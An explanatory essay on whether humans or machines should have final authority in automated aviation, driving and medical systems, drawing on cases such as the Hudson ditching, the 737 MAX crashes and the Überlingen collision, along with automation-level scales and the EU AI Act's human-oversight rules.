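# Who should have the final say in automated traffic and medical systems, the human or the machine

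## What it means to have the final say

Automated systems assist people in airliner cockpits, in cars and, increasingly, in hospitals. They hold an aircraft on course, brake a car ahead of a collision or mark a suspicious patch on a scan. Occasionally the person's decision conflicts with the system's, and final authority is the power to determine which one takes effect. Designers and lawmakers usually assign this authority in advance, because many of these conflicts last a few seconds and leave no time for discussion.

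Automated traffic and medical systems differ in who has the final say, and people who study automation disagree about who should have it. Some want a human always to be able to decide. Others would let the machine decide wherever it performs better or a human has too little time, and still others would settle the matter case by case. Sceptics add that humans often have the final say formally but not in practice. All these positions depend on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse, and one short flight illustrates most of them.

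### A captain and a flight computer

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Less than two minutes later, it hit a flock of Canada geese and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain judged that he could not reach a runway and chose to land on the Hudson River. The flight lasted five minutes and eight seconds, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

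To land softly on water, a pilot has to flare, raising the nose just before touchdown so that the wings give more lift and the descent slows. This also increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Past a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's flight computers guard against this with a function called alpha protection, which caps the angle of attack however hard the pilot pulls on the sidestick.

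Flight 1549 was slow enough in its last 150 feet to trigger the angle-of-attack protection. The captain pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and had it fully back in the last 50. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report found that the computers had weakened the effect of that pull. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5 for its weight and configuration, even though the captain was commanding more nose-up.

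Everyone survived, five of them with serious injuries, and water came in through the damaged rear fuselage. The FAA history states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB is more cautious, listing the weakened stick response among several things that make it hard for a pilot to hit the touchdown conditions Airbus had assumed for a ditching. It also points out that the protection let the captain pull all the way back with no risk of a stall, which is valuable when gliding an airliner onto a river without power. Airbus's training material had not covered the weakened stick response, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach it.

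When Airbus designed the A320, it decided that the aircraft's protection would prevail over the crew. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of human factors in air traffic control, explains that crews could override this protection only by turning off certain flight control computers, which was hardly practical at 50 feet. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas faced the same hazard but gave crews the final say, designing the 777 and MD-11 with "soft" limits that a crew could override.

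### Acting, deciding and answering for it

In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it, apparently without exception. On Flight 1549, the captain had that authority in practice for most of the flight, but not over the angle of attack. He chose the river over the runways that controllers offered him, chose the flap setting, and declined more flap when the first officer suggested it. He and the first officer also ignored a run of automated ground-proximity warnings.

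Final authority applies to a particular decision, not to a job title or a whole vehicle. The law can give it to one party while the system's design gives it to another.

Having the final say is also separate from acting. An autopilot can move an aircraft's controls for hours, but the pilots keep final authority because they can disconnect it. Responsibility is different again. It means being answerable, morally or legally, for the outcome, and it can fall on someone who lacked authority. British rules on airborne collision avoidance come close to such a split. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the system's resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Yet the authority's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot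 responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, advises that as long as humans are responsible for a task, they must have the authority to exercise that responsibility, through controls such as a manual override. Taken strictly, this principle conflicts with the A320's hard limit. A defender of Airbus could reply that a captain's responsibility includes not stalling the aircraft, and that the limit helps the captain meet it. The principle is attractive, but it does not settle how much authority a given responsibility requires.

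In this field, an override is a person's rejection or reversal of what a machine advises or does. Two common phrases describe how a system can allow for overrides. With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts while a person watches and may intervene. Both arrangements give the human final authority, but when the person is distracted or slow to respond, a machine with a human on the loop carries on instead of waiting for approval.

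### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers have tried since the 1970s to put such arrangements in order. The best-known attempt comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control underwater vehicles, and their mechanical arms, from a distance. Their scale has ten levels. In the version that Sheridan published in 1987, they run roughly as follows:

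1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the possible actions.
3. It cuts these down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts by itself and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts by itself and tells the person only on request.
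9. It acts by itself and tells the person only if it is programmed to judge that it should.
10. It decides and acts alone and takes no account of the person.

The machine starts to act at level 5, but the human keeps final authority until level 7. At level 5 the human is in the loop. At level 6 the human still has the final say, but only until the time allowed for a veto runs out. According to the National Research Council's reading of the scale, the operator at level 7 and above may learn what the machine did but cannot influence the decision.

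No level of automation is best for every task. The council says most people would be happy with an alarm clock at level 7 or above, but would want a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. It adds that the right level can change from moment to moment, as when a pilot selects more or less automation for a manoeuvre.

An autopilot fits neither level 6 nor level 7 of the scale. It acts continuously, without waiting for approval or offering a veto beforehand, but the pilot can disconnect it at any time. Because the scale is a single line from "human does all" to "computer does all", every gain in automation counts as a loss of human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

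In the same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a refinement that divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system is described by a separate level for each stage instead of a single number.

The A320's alpha protection is highly automated at every stage. Sensors measure the state of the aircraft, computers compare it with the limit and set the cap, and the controls respond, all without a request to the pilot. This is about level 7 on the ten-level scale, because the system acts on its own but informs the crew, using a black and amber strip beside the airspeed display to show when they have reached the protected range. But a pilot can miss information that is on display. The NTSB judged that strain had narrowed the captain's attention, making it hard for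 him to keep track of his low speed. The spoken low-speed warning probably never sounded, because ground-proximity alerts had priority over it and 15 of them occurred in the last 300 feet.

When a chest scan is checked for nodules, or small growths, a scanner gathers the image and software does much of the analysis. At the decision stage the software only recommends, which is level 4, and the radiologist, the physician who reads the scan, accepts or rejects the finding. If the radiologist then writes the report unaided, the last stage is at level 1. Other products draft the report, which raises the last stage to level 5 if the text goes out on the radiologist's approval. Some only flag the images that need urgent attention. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable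 Magazine.

Heavy automation of the analysis stage can also weaken human control at the decision stage, even when a person still formally makes the decision. These image-reading systems typically don't show how they reached a result, and the magazine reports that this makes it harder for radiologists to use their veto well.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, sets out a six-level scale for road vehicles. Level 0 is no driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the software does part of the steering, braking and accelerating, and a human driver must supervise throughout. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but the phrase commonly covers Level 2 as well. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task without supervision. At Level 3, a fallback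 user must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system drives without a fallback user within stated conditions, such as a mapped city, and a Level 5 system does so wherever a human driver could.

These levels are a poor guide to who has final authority, and SAE did not design them for that purpose. They describe the role each party is supposed to have. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it." The standard also leaves out automatic emergency braking because it steps in only for a moment, even though a car braking when its driver has not is one of the clearest cases of machine and human differing on the road.

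The public uses the levels anyway. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale. They found that people learn about it through the media and consider it when deciding which car to buy. They also found that what the standard sets out differs from what these groups understand and need, but they doubted that a clearly better scale would be easy to write.

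### Two ways to get it wrong

If the human has final authority, four outcomes are possible, because the machine can be right or wrong and the human can accept or override its output.

| | Human accepts | Human overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Correct result | **Wrongful override** |
| **Machine is wrong** | **Missed machine error** | Correct result, thanks to the human |

Most arguments about the final say are about how often each of the two bold outcomes occurs and how serious its consequences are. The consequences can differ greatly even within one cell. Missed machine errors are an example. If software reports a tumour that is not there and the radiologist agrees, the patient may face needless tests. If it overlooks a real one and the radiologist agrees, the disease goes untreated.

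A count of overrides does not by itself show whether they were correct. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override warnings from electronic records, such as those about dangerous drug combinations, roughly half the time. The warnings may have been bad, or the physicians may have been wrong to dismiss them. The count is more useful when the machine's accuracy is known. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives the example of a radiologist who accepts the software's result 99 times in 100 when the software is right only 95 times. The radiologist rejected at most one of the five wrong results, so at least four errors got through. If the radiologist had instead rejected 15 of the 100 results, at least ten of those overrides would have been wrong.

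Missed machine errors have two well-known psychological causes, which writers often confuse. Automation complacency is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is giving a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, more weight than the other evidence warrants. Suppose software fails to flag a small bleed on a brain scan. A complacent radiologist, used to software that is nearly always right, skims the scan and never sees the bleed. One with automation bias sees a faint shadow but dismisses it because the software raised no alarm, so she needed a reason to trust what she saw, whereas the complacent radiologist needed a reason to look.

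Wrongful overrides often start from distrust. Image-reading software makes some mistakes that no trained person would make. Kottler observes that after one silly false alarm, a radiologist may decide the system is stupid and dismiss its correct findings too.

When the machine has the final say, as it did over the Hudson, the human and the machine switch places in the table. The errors to count are the sound human actions the machine blocks and the bad ones it allows.

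### Who has final authority now

Current practice follows no single principle. Software has the final say in a few places, where its designers or regulators have limited it to a narrow task or stated conditions. Elsewhere a person has the final say, sometimes after the machine has already acted.

In air traffic management, the new software is still advisory. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a planning layer, due to begin operating in autumn 2026, that leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a contract for flow-management software in June of that year.

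| System | What the machine does | Who has final authority |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft autopilot | Flies the path that the pilots have set | The pilot, who can disconnect it; on some aircraft, built-in flight limits still apply |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Issues a resolution advisory | The advisory outranks the controller; the pilot may depart from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft |
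| Air traffic flow software | Predicts congestion and supports planning of routes and timings | People; controllers stay responsible for separating aircraft |
| Driver assistance | Steers and brakes under constant supervision | The driver, who can steer or brake against it |
| Robotaxi | Performs the whole driving task within stated conditions | The software, for the driving; no one on board supervises it |
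| AI-assisted mammography | Marks or scores suspicious areas on a breast X-ray | The radiologist |
| Autonomous retinal screening | Reports whether photographs of the eye show signs of diabetic disease | The software, for the screening result; a clinician decides on treatment |
| Automated insulin delivery | Adjusts insulin from glucose readings every few minutes | The wearer, who can suspend it; until then the software doses without asking |

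## The case for giving the human the final say

The classic statement of this view is *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), which set out a philosophy of automation for NASA soon after the A320 began limiting what its pilots could do. Charles Billings began as a flight surgeon and later helped create NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents.

Billings began with responsibility. The pilot answers for the safety of the flight, and US regulations give the pilot nearly unlimited authority for that reason. Billings concluded that the human operator must be in command, and he derived his other requirements from that. To command an operation, a person must take an active part in it, which requires current information about it. Because machines fail, people must also be able to monitor them, which is possible only if the machines normally behave predictably. A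 pilot who doesn't know what the autopilot usually does can't tell when it has gone wrong. Machines should monitor people too, and each needs information about the other's goals.

Billings credited ground-proximity warnings with a sharp fall, after 1975, in accidents where crews flew a working airliner into the ground, and he accepted that machines must take on tasks too fast for people. But he opposed automation that had become "insubordinate". He argued that automation should not be able to stall an aircraft, overspeed it or fly it into the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then". One of his examples was a type of engine controller that cut an engine back to idle when it detected an overspeed, whether or not the other engines were working. Crews could not disable this feature.

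He also wanted pilots to be able to exceed an aircraft's normal limits unless designers had "truly compelling reasons" to prevent it, a position that matches Boeing's in the dispute over hard and soft limits. In several incidents, pilots had pulled more g than the rules allowed, which hard limits would have prevented, and had nearly always brought the aircraft back, though damaged. But a list of recoveries is a biased sample because it omits flights on which a pilot exceeded a limit by mistake and a hard limit would have saved everyone.

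*Human-centred automation for ATM* (Dekker, 2014) applies the argument to air traffic control. Sidney Dekker was Billings's research assistant in the 1990s, when planners were enthusiastic about "Free Flight", which would let aircraft choose their own routes. The planners conceded that controllers could not spot every conflict among random routes and would have to rely on software. Billings objected that the controller would still take the blame, and that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something they lack full authority over. Dekker therefore considers the question ethical as well as technical.

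Current design advice still includes this principle. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) reviews 120 articles and sets out fourteen rules for machines that work alongside people, including one to defer to people.

### Failures that nobody planned for

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no working flight controls. No procedure covered this because the designers had considered it practically impossible. The crew found they could roughly steer the plane by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

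Billings cites this accident among his reasons for keeping people at the centre of aviation. Aircraft and automation both fail in ways their designers did not imagine. People can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and apply what they have learned to new problems.

Billings's argument has weakened since he made it. NASA engineers later wrote software that steers an airliner by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 they used it to land an MD-11, a descendant of the DC-10. People have to improvise the first time an unforeseen failure happens, but designers can then build in a response. Billings was also comparing pilots with the computers of 1991, which he thought could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains. Current AI systems are far more general.

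A machine's safety record comes from conditions it has already met, so the record is least informative when conditions are new. The same is true of a pilot's record. But a crew and a computer are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, which is a good reason to have both, though a weaker reason to let the crew prevail whenever the two disagree.

### Acting on a false reading

A machine can also be wrong about something ordinary and act on the error with full force. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example.

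Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack rose too far, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors without checking it against the other.

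On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. According to the preliminary findings summarised in *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* (2019), a British government article, the sensor falsely indicated a stall, and MCAS responded by pointing the nose down. The captain raised it again with switches on his control wheel, but a few seconds later MCAS pushed it back down. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

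The pilots had three ways to resist:

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | None. On older 737s this stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had designed MCAS to continue regardless |
| Press the switches on the control wheel | Raised the nose and interrupted MCAS, which could start again five seconds after the pilot let go |
| Flip two cutout switches | Stopped MCAS for good, but also cut power to the switches on the control wheel and left only a wheel to turn by hand |

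The cutout switches were an effective override. The day before, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft, with the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the crew of Flight 610 also had to cope with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. According to the British article, a light that would have alerted the crew to the faulty sensor before take-off was optional equipment, and Lion Air's aircraft did not have it.

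After the crash, Boeing told pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crew flipped the switches as instructed. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. The pilots restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

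Boeing's stated philosophy was that the pilot is the final authority, and the British article raised the question of whether the company had kept to it. By Billings's standards, it had not. The software flew two aircraft into the ground without instruction from their pilots, and the first crew did not know it existed. If pilots must diagnose an unfamiliar system within seconds to override it, their final authority is largely nominal. The article also gives a reason to treat software errors as more dangerous than human ones. A pilot's mistake usually endangers one flight, whereas a faulty update can reach a whole fleet at once.

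In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesign of MCAS, which now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also practise handling it in a simulator. Most of these changes return authority to the crew. Comparing the sensors instead makes the machine less likely to be wrong, so people who would give the machine the final say can demand it too. The A320, with its hard limits, carries three such sensors.

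People can also work against a machine that is acting correctly. In 1994 the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his children sit at the controls. One of them pressed on the control column for 30 seconds, long enough to disconnect the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Only a silent light indicated this, and the pilots missed it. The aircraft began to stall, an automatic system lowered the nose to recover, and both pilots struggled with the controls until the aircraft hit a mountain range. According to the British article, investigators later concluded that the aircraft would have recovered if the pilots had let go of the column and re-engaged the autopilot. The pilots had full authority and used it to make things worse, though Billings's followers can fairly reply that the crew did not understand what the automation was doing.

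### What the patient wants

The right choice in some medical decisions depends on the patient's preferences. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy and followed them for about 15 years. Around 3% died of the disease, with little difference between the groups. Surgery left more men incontinent or impotent, while the cancer spread in more of the men who were monitored. The best choice for each man depends on which of these outcomes he would mind most. Even software that predicted every outcome perfectly could not settle that for him. Doctors also need his consent before they can treat him.

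This is a strong argument for giving the patient the final say, but it doesn't obviously support giving it to the doctor. Doctors misjudge what patients want, and a program with unlimited time might draw out their wishes better than a doctor in a hurried consultation. A good doctor may still notice that someone has agreed to an operation without understanding it. That is a reason to have a doctor in the room, but less clearly a reason to let the doctor overrule a correct diagnosis.

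The argument also covers only part of medicine. Whether a brain scan shows a bleed is a question of fact. Values do affect how the software is set, since a more sensitive threshold finds more disease but also alarms more healthy people. However, people can choose the threshold in advance without reviewing every result. The argument hardly applies to traffic, because everyone on board wants to avoid a collision.

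### Someone to answer for it

Nobody can strike a machine off the medical register or make it answer to a bereaved family for what it did. Many people therefore conclude that a person must make the decision. Billings argues more carefully that whoever carries the responsibility must have matching authority.

But lawmakers can satisfy that principle either by giving authority to the pilot or doctor who already carries the responsibility, or by moving the responsibility to the company that built or operates the machine. The principle itself is no reason to prefer the first option, and the choice depends largely on how liability works in practice. The principle does rule out the arrangement on the 737 MAX, where the pilots were responsible for an aircraft whose behaviour Boeing had not fully explained to them.

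Requiring a person to answer for a system's decisions can also lead to someone who approves them only as a formality. Billings suggested that automation should act only with a pilot's consent, rather than acting unless the pilot objects, because this might keep pilots involved. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop such consent from becoming "perfunctory".

### SMART and the American controllers

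In air traffic control, nearly everyone with a public position endorses human authority, including the software's vendors. The FAA's SMART system (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) began limited operation around Washington, D.C. on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed what an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle. It recommends changes to routes and departure times, and planners can use its forecasts hours, days or weeks ahead.

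According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them.

Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, which is building SMART, says "the machine never makes a decision" (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace (FedScoop, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, 2026). The controllers' union agrees. Its president, Nick Daniels, had said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" and would be responsible for human lives (*FAA SMART airspace tool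 could demo in September*, 2026).

The assurance is easier to believe here than in a cockpit. A manager who receives a proposal to delay a departure tomorrow has time to think about it, and a bad proposal usually leads to delay or wasted fuel rather than a collision, because controllers still separate the aircraft. FedScoop reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. By 10 November the FAA credited it with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. A count of the recommendations that managers rejected would be better evidence of how closely people are judging them.

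Few of the objections to SMART are about the software overruling anyone. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the union told NPR it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and could not speak to its effect on controllers. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had learned that controllers had received no training on the software before its launch. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR he was not worried about the software going rogue but doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

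The dispute intensified on 10 November, when the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that handle en-route traffic, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Two weeks later, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* (2026), 24 House Democrats called the system "largely untested" and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. Their letter also mentioned a telecommunications failure that grounded flights across the country on 13 November. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026).

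FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating the SMART tool with airlines, and that it ran separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. Representative Hank Johnson asked what benchmarks had shown it was ready to expand, and Bedford named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* (2026). Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said that if SMART really left controllers' procedures unchanged, the aviation unions should be saying so too, but they were saying the opposite.

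People formally have final authority over SMART. The critics are asking about Billings's other conditions, whether those people are involved, informed and able to tell when the software is wrong. The reassurance that controllers remain in charge is also somewhat imprecise. Controllers are in charge of separating aircraft, but a local manager accepts or rejects the schedule that determines how much traffic they must separate.

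### What the doctors' organisations want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that it should support human judgement, not replace it. According to a framework the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, individual tasks will change with the technology, but physicians' responsibilities will stay much the same: human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a similar position in 2024, calling for AI to complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not supplant them.

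The AMA's framework appeared the same week as a JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that autonomous AI is or soon will be better than doctors at many cognitive tasks. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He questioned whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and called medicine an art that AI tools can augment. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

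Whyte is surely right that medicine is more than a set of tasks, but this does not answer the essay's own argument. If software diagnoses more accurately than a physician, the physician may still be indispensable for comforting the patient and discussing treatment but have no good claim to overrule the diagnosis. To defend a human final say over the diagnosis, Whyte would need to show that physicians' overrides improve it. His question about chest pain concerns what patients will accept, which matters a good deal but can change as people get used to a technology.

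Practising physicians overwhelmingly share his view, at least when asked in general terms. In a poll by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* (2026), which reports these figures, gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. The physicians were also being asked about their own authority. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would want to keep the final say on a task where the software made fewer errors than they did.

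The same article shows that the question is still remote from most doctors' daily work. In a March survey by the AMA, only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Among those who used AI at all, 39% used it to summarise research or standards of care, and 30% to draft treatment plans.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union has written much of this thinking into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body before sale.

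As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
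- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Most of the list matches what Billings wanted, which was for people to have information, understanding and a way to intervene. The list does not require a human in the loop for every decision. An insulin pump that doses automatically could comply with a human on the loop, provided the wearer can understand and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

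The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest of the five in Article 14. Designers must help people stay aware of the bias, but a radiologist can be well aware of it and still miss the machine's errors. The article sets no standard for how many of those errors the overseer should catch.

The article also does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. These remain under their own safety laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws. The Act as adopted set a starting date of 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, to allow time for the technical standards that manufacturers would use to show compliance.

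## The case for giving the machine the final say

A human override protects people only if the person has time to judge the situation and judges it better than the machine would. Supporters of machine authority argue that one or both of these conditions are often not met. A lack of time justifies giving the machine the final say for a few seconds in an emergency, even if a person with an hour to think would choose better. Better judgement on the machine's part would justify giving it the final say even when nobody is in a hurry, which is a much larger claim. Most of the evidence about time comes from aviation, and most of the evidence about judgement comes from medicine.

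### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying 60 passengers, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which issues resolution advisories to pilots.

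A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, he was alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He did not know that maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his radar screen. His direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were down, and a delayed Airbus approaching another airport took up most of his attention.

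| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call the Zurich controller. The Boeing has just reached the same altitude |
| 21:33:24 | A controller in Karlsruhe sees a conflict warning and tries to phone Zurich, but cannot get through |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and instructs the Tupolev to descend |
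| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues an advisory to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing. Both crews start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues an advisory to the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues an advisory to the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

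Three seconds after the first advisory, a copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's captain pointed out that it was an instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly eased back on the column, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The crew had grounds for obeying the controller, since their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU also found that the international rules of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory.

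The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. If both had obeyed the same one, they would probably have avoided the collision, so the accident is not simply a case of a machine that was right and a human who was wrong. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed underneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the two would have moved apart as TCAS intended.

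The accident therefore shows that pilots need a clear rule about whether to follow the advisory or the controller. The case for ranking the advisory first is that TCAS had information the controller lacked. TCAS was coordinating both aircraft, while the controller had given an instruction to only one. He could not see the advisories on his screen, and when the Boeing's crew reported theirs by radio, other transmissions drowned out the message. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

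Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller instructs otherwise. International rules now require this and forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the encounter is over. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol ranks an advisory above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

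### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

TCAS works independently of controllers and their radar. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, gets their altitude from the replies, and calculates their distance from the delay. It then estimates the time until the closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. When that time falls below a threshold, which varies with altitude, the system first alerts the pilots to the traffic and then issues a resolution advisory.

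The software projects both a climb and a descent, allowing a few seconds for the pilot to react, and normally selects the one that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still leaves enough distance. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that if one issues a climb, the other issues a descent. This makes it dangerous for only one pilot to override the system, because a pilot who goes the opposite way flies towards the space into which the system is sending the other aircraft.

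A newer system, ACAS X, replaces these hand-written rules with a table that a computer works out in advance. Vincent Bianco, a former US air traffic manager, describes its development at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. The engineers modelled an encounter as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of making a series of decisions without knowing the exact situation. Here the uncertainty is about where the aircraft are, how fast they are moving and how the pilots will respond.

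The engineers gave each outcome a penalty, very high for a collision and low for a needless alert. The computer then worked backwards from the closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. In flight, the system estimates how likely it is to be in each situation and weights the entries in the table accordingly.

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If staying silent leaves a 1 in 100 chance of collision, silence has an expected penalty of 100. If advising a climb cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 20, made up of 10 for the remaining risk and 10 for the alert, so the system issues the advisory. If silence carried a risk of only 1 in 2,000, its expected penalty would be 5, less than the penalty for the alert alone, and the system would stay silent.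 As with the threshold in scan-reading software, people make the value judgement in advance, when they set the penalties.

ICAO adopted the version for airliners in 2022, and Europe approved it for use in March 2025. Bianco concludes that politicians debating whether AI belongs in air traffic management are years late, since a system whose instructions override those of controllers is already flying. He calls the method machine learning, which stretches the term, because the computer optimised a model that engineers had written and did not learn from examples as a language model does. His explanation for the lack of controversy is more persuasive. The system is a last resort, can issue only collision-avoidance manoeuvres, and was the subject of about 15 years of work by its developers and regulators.

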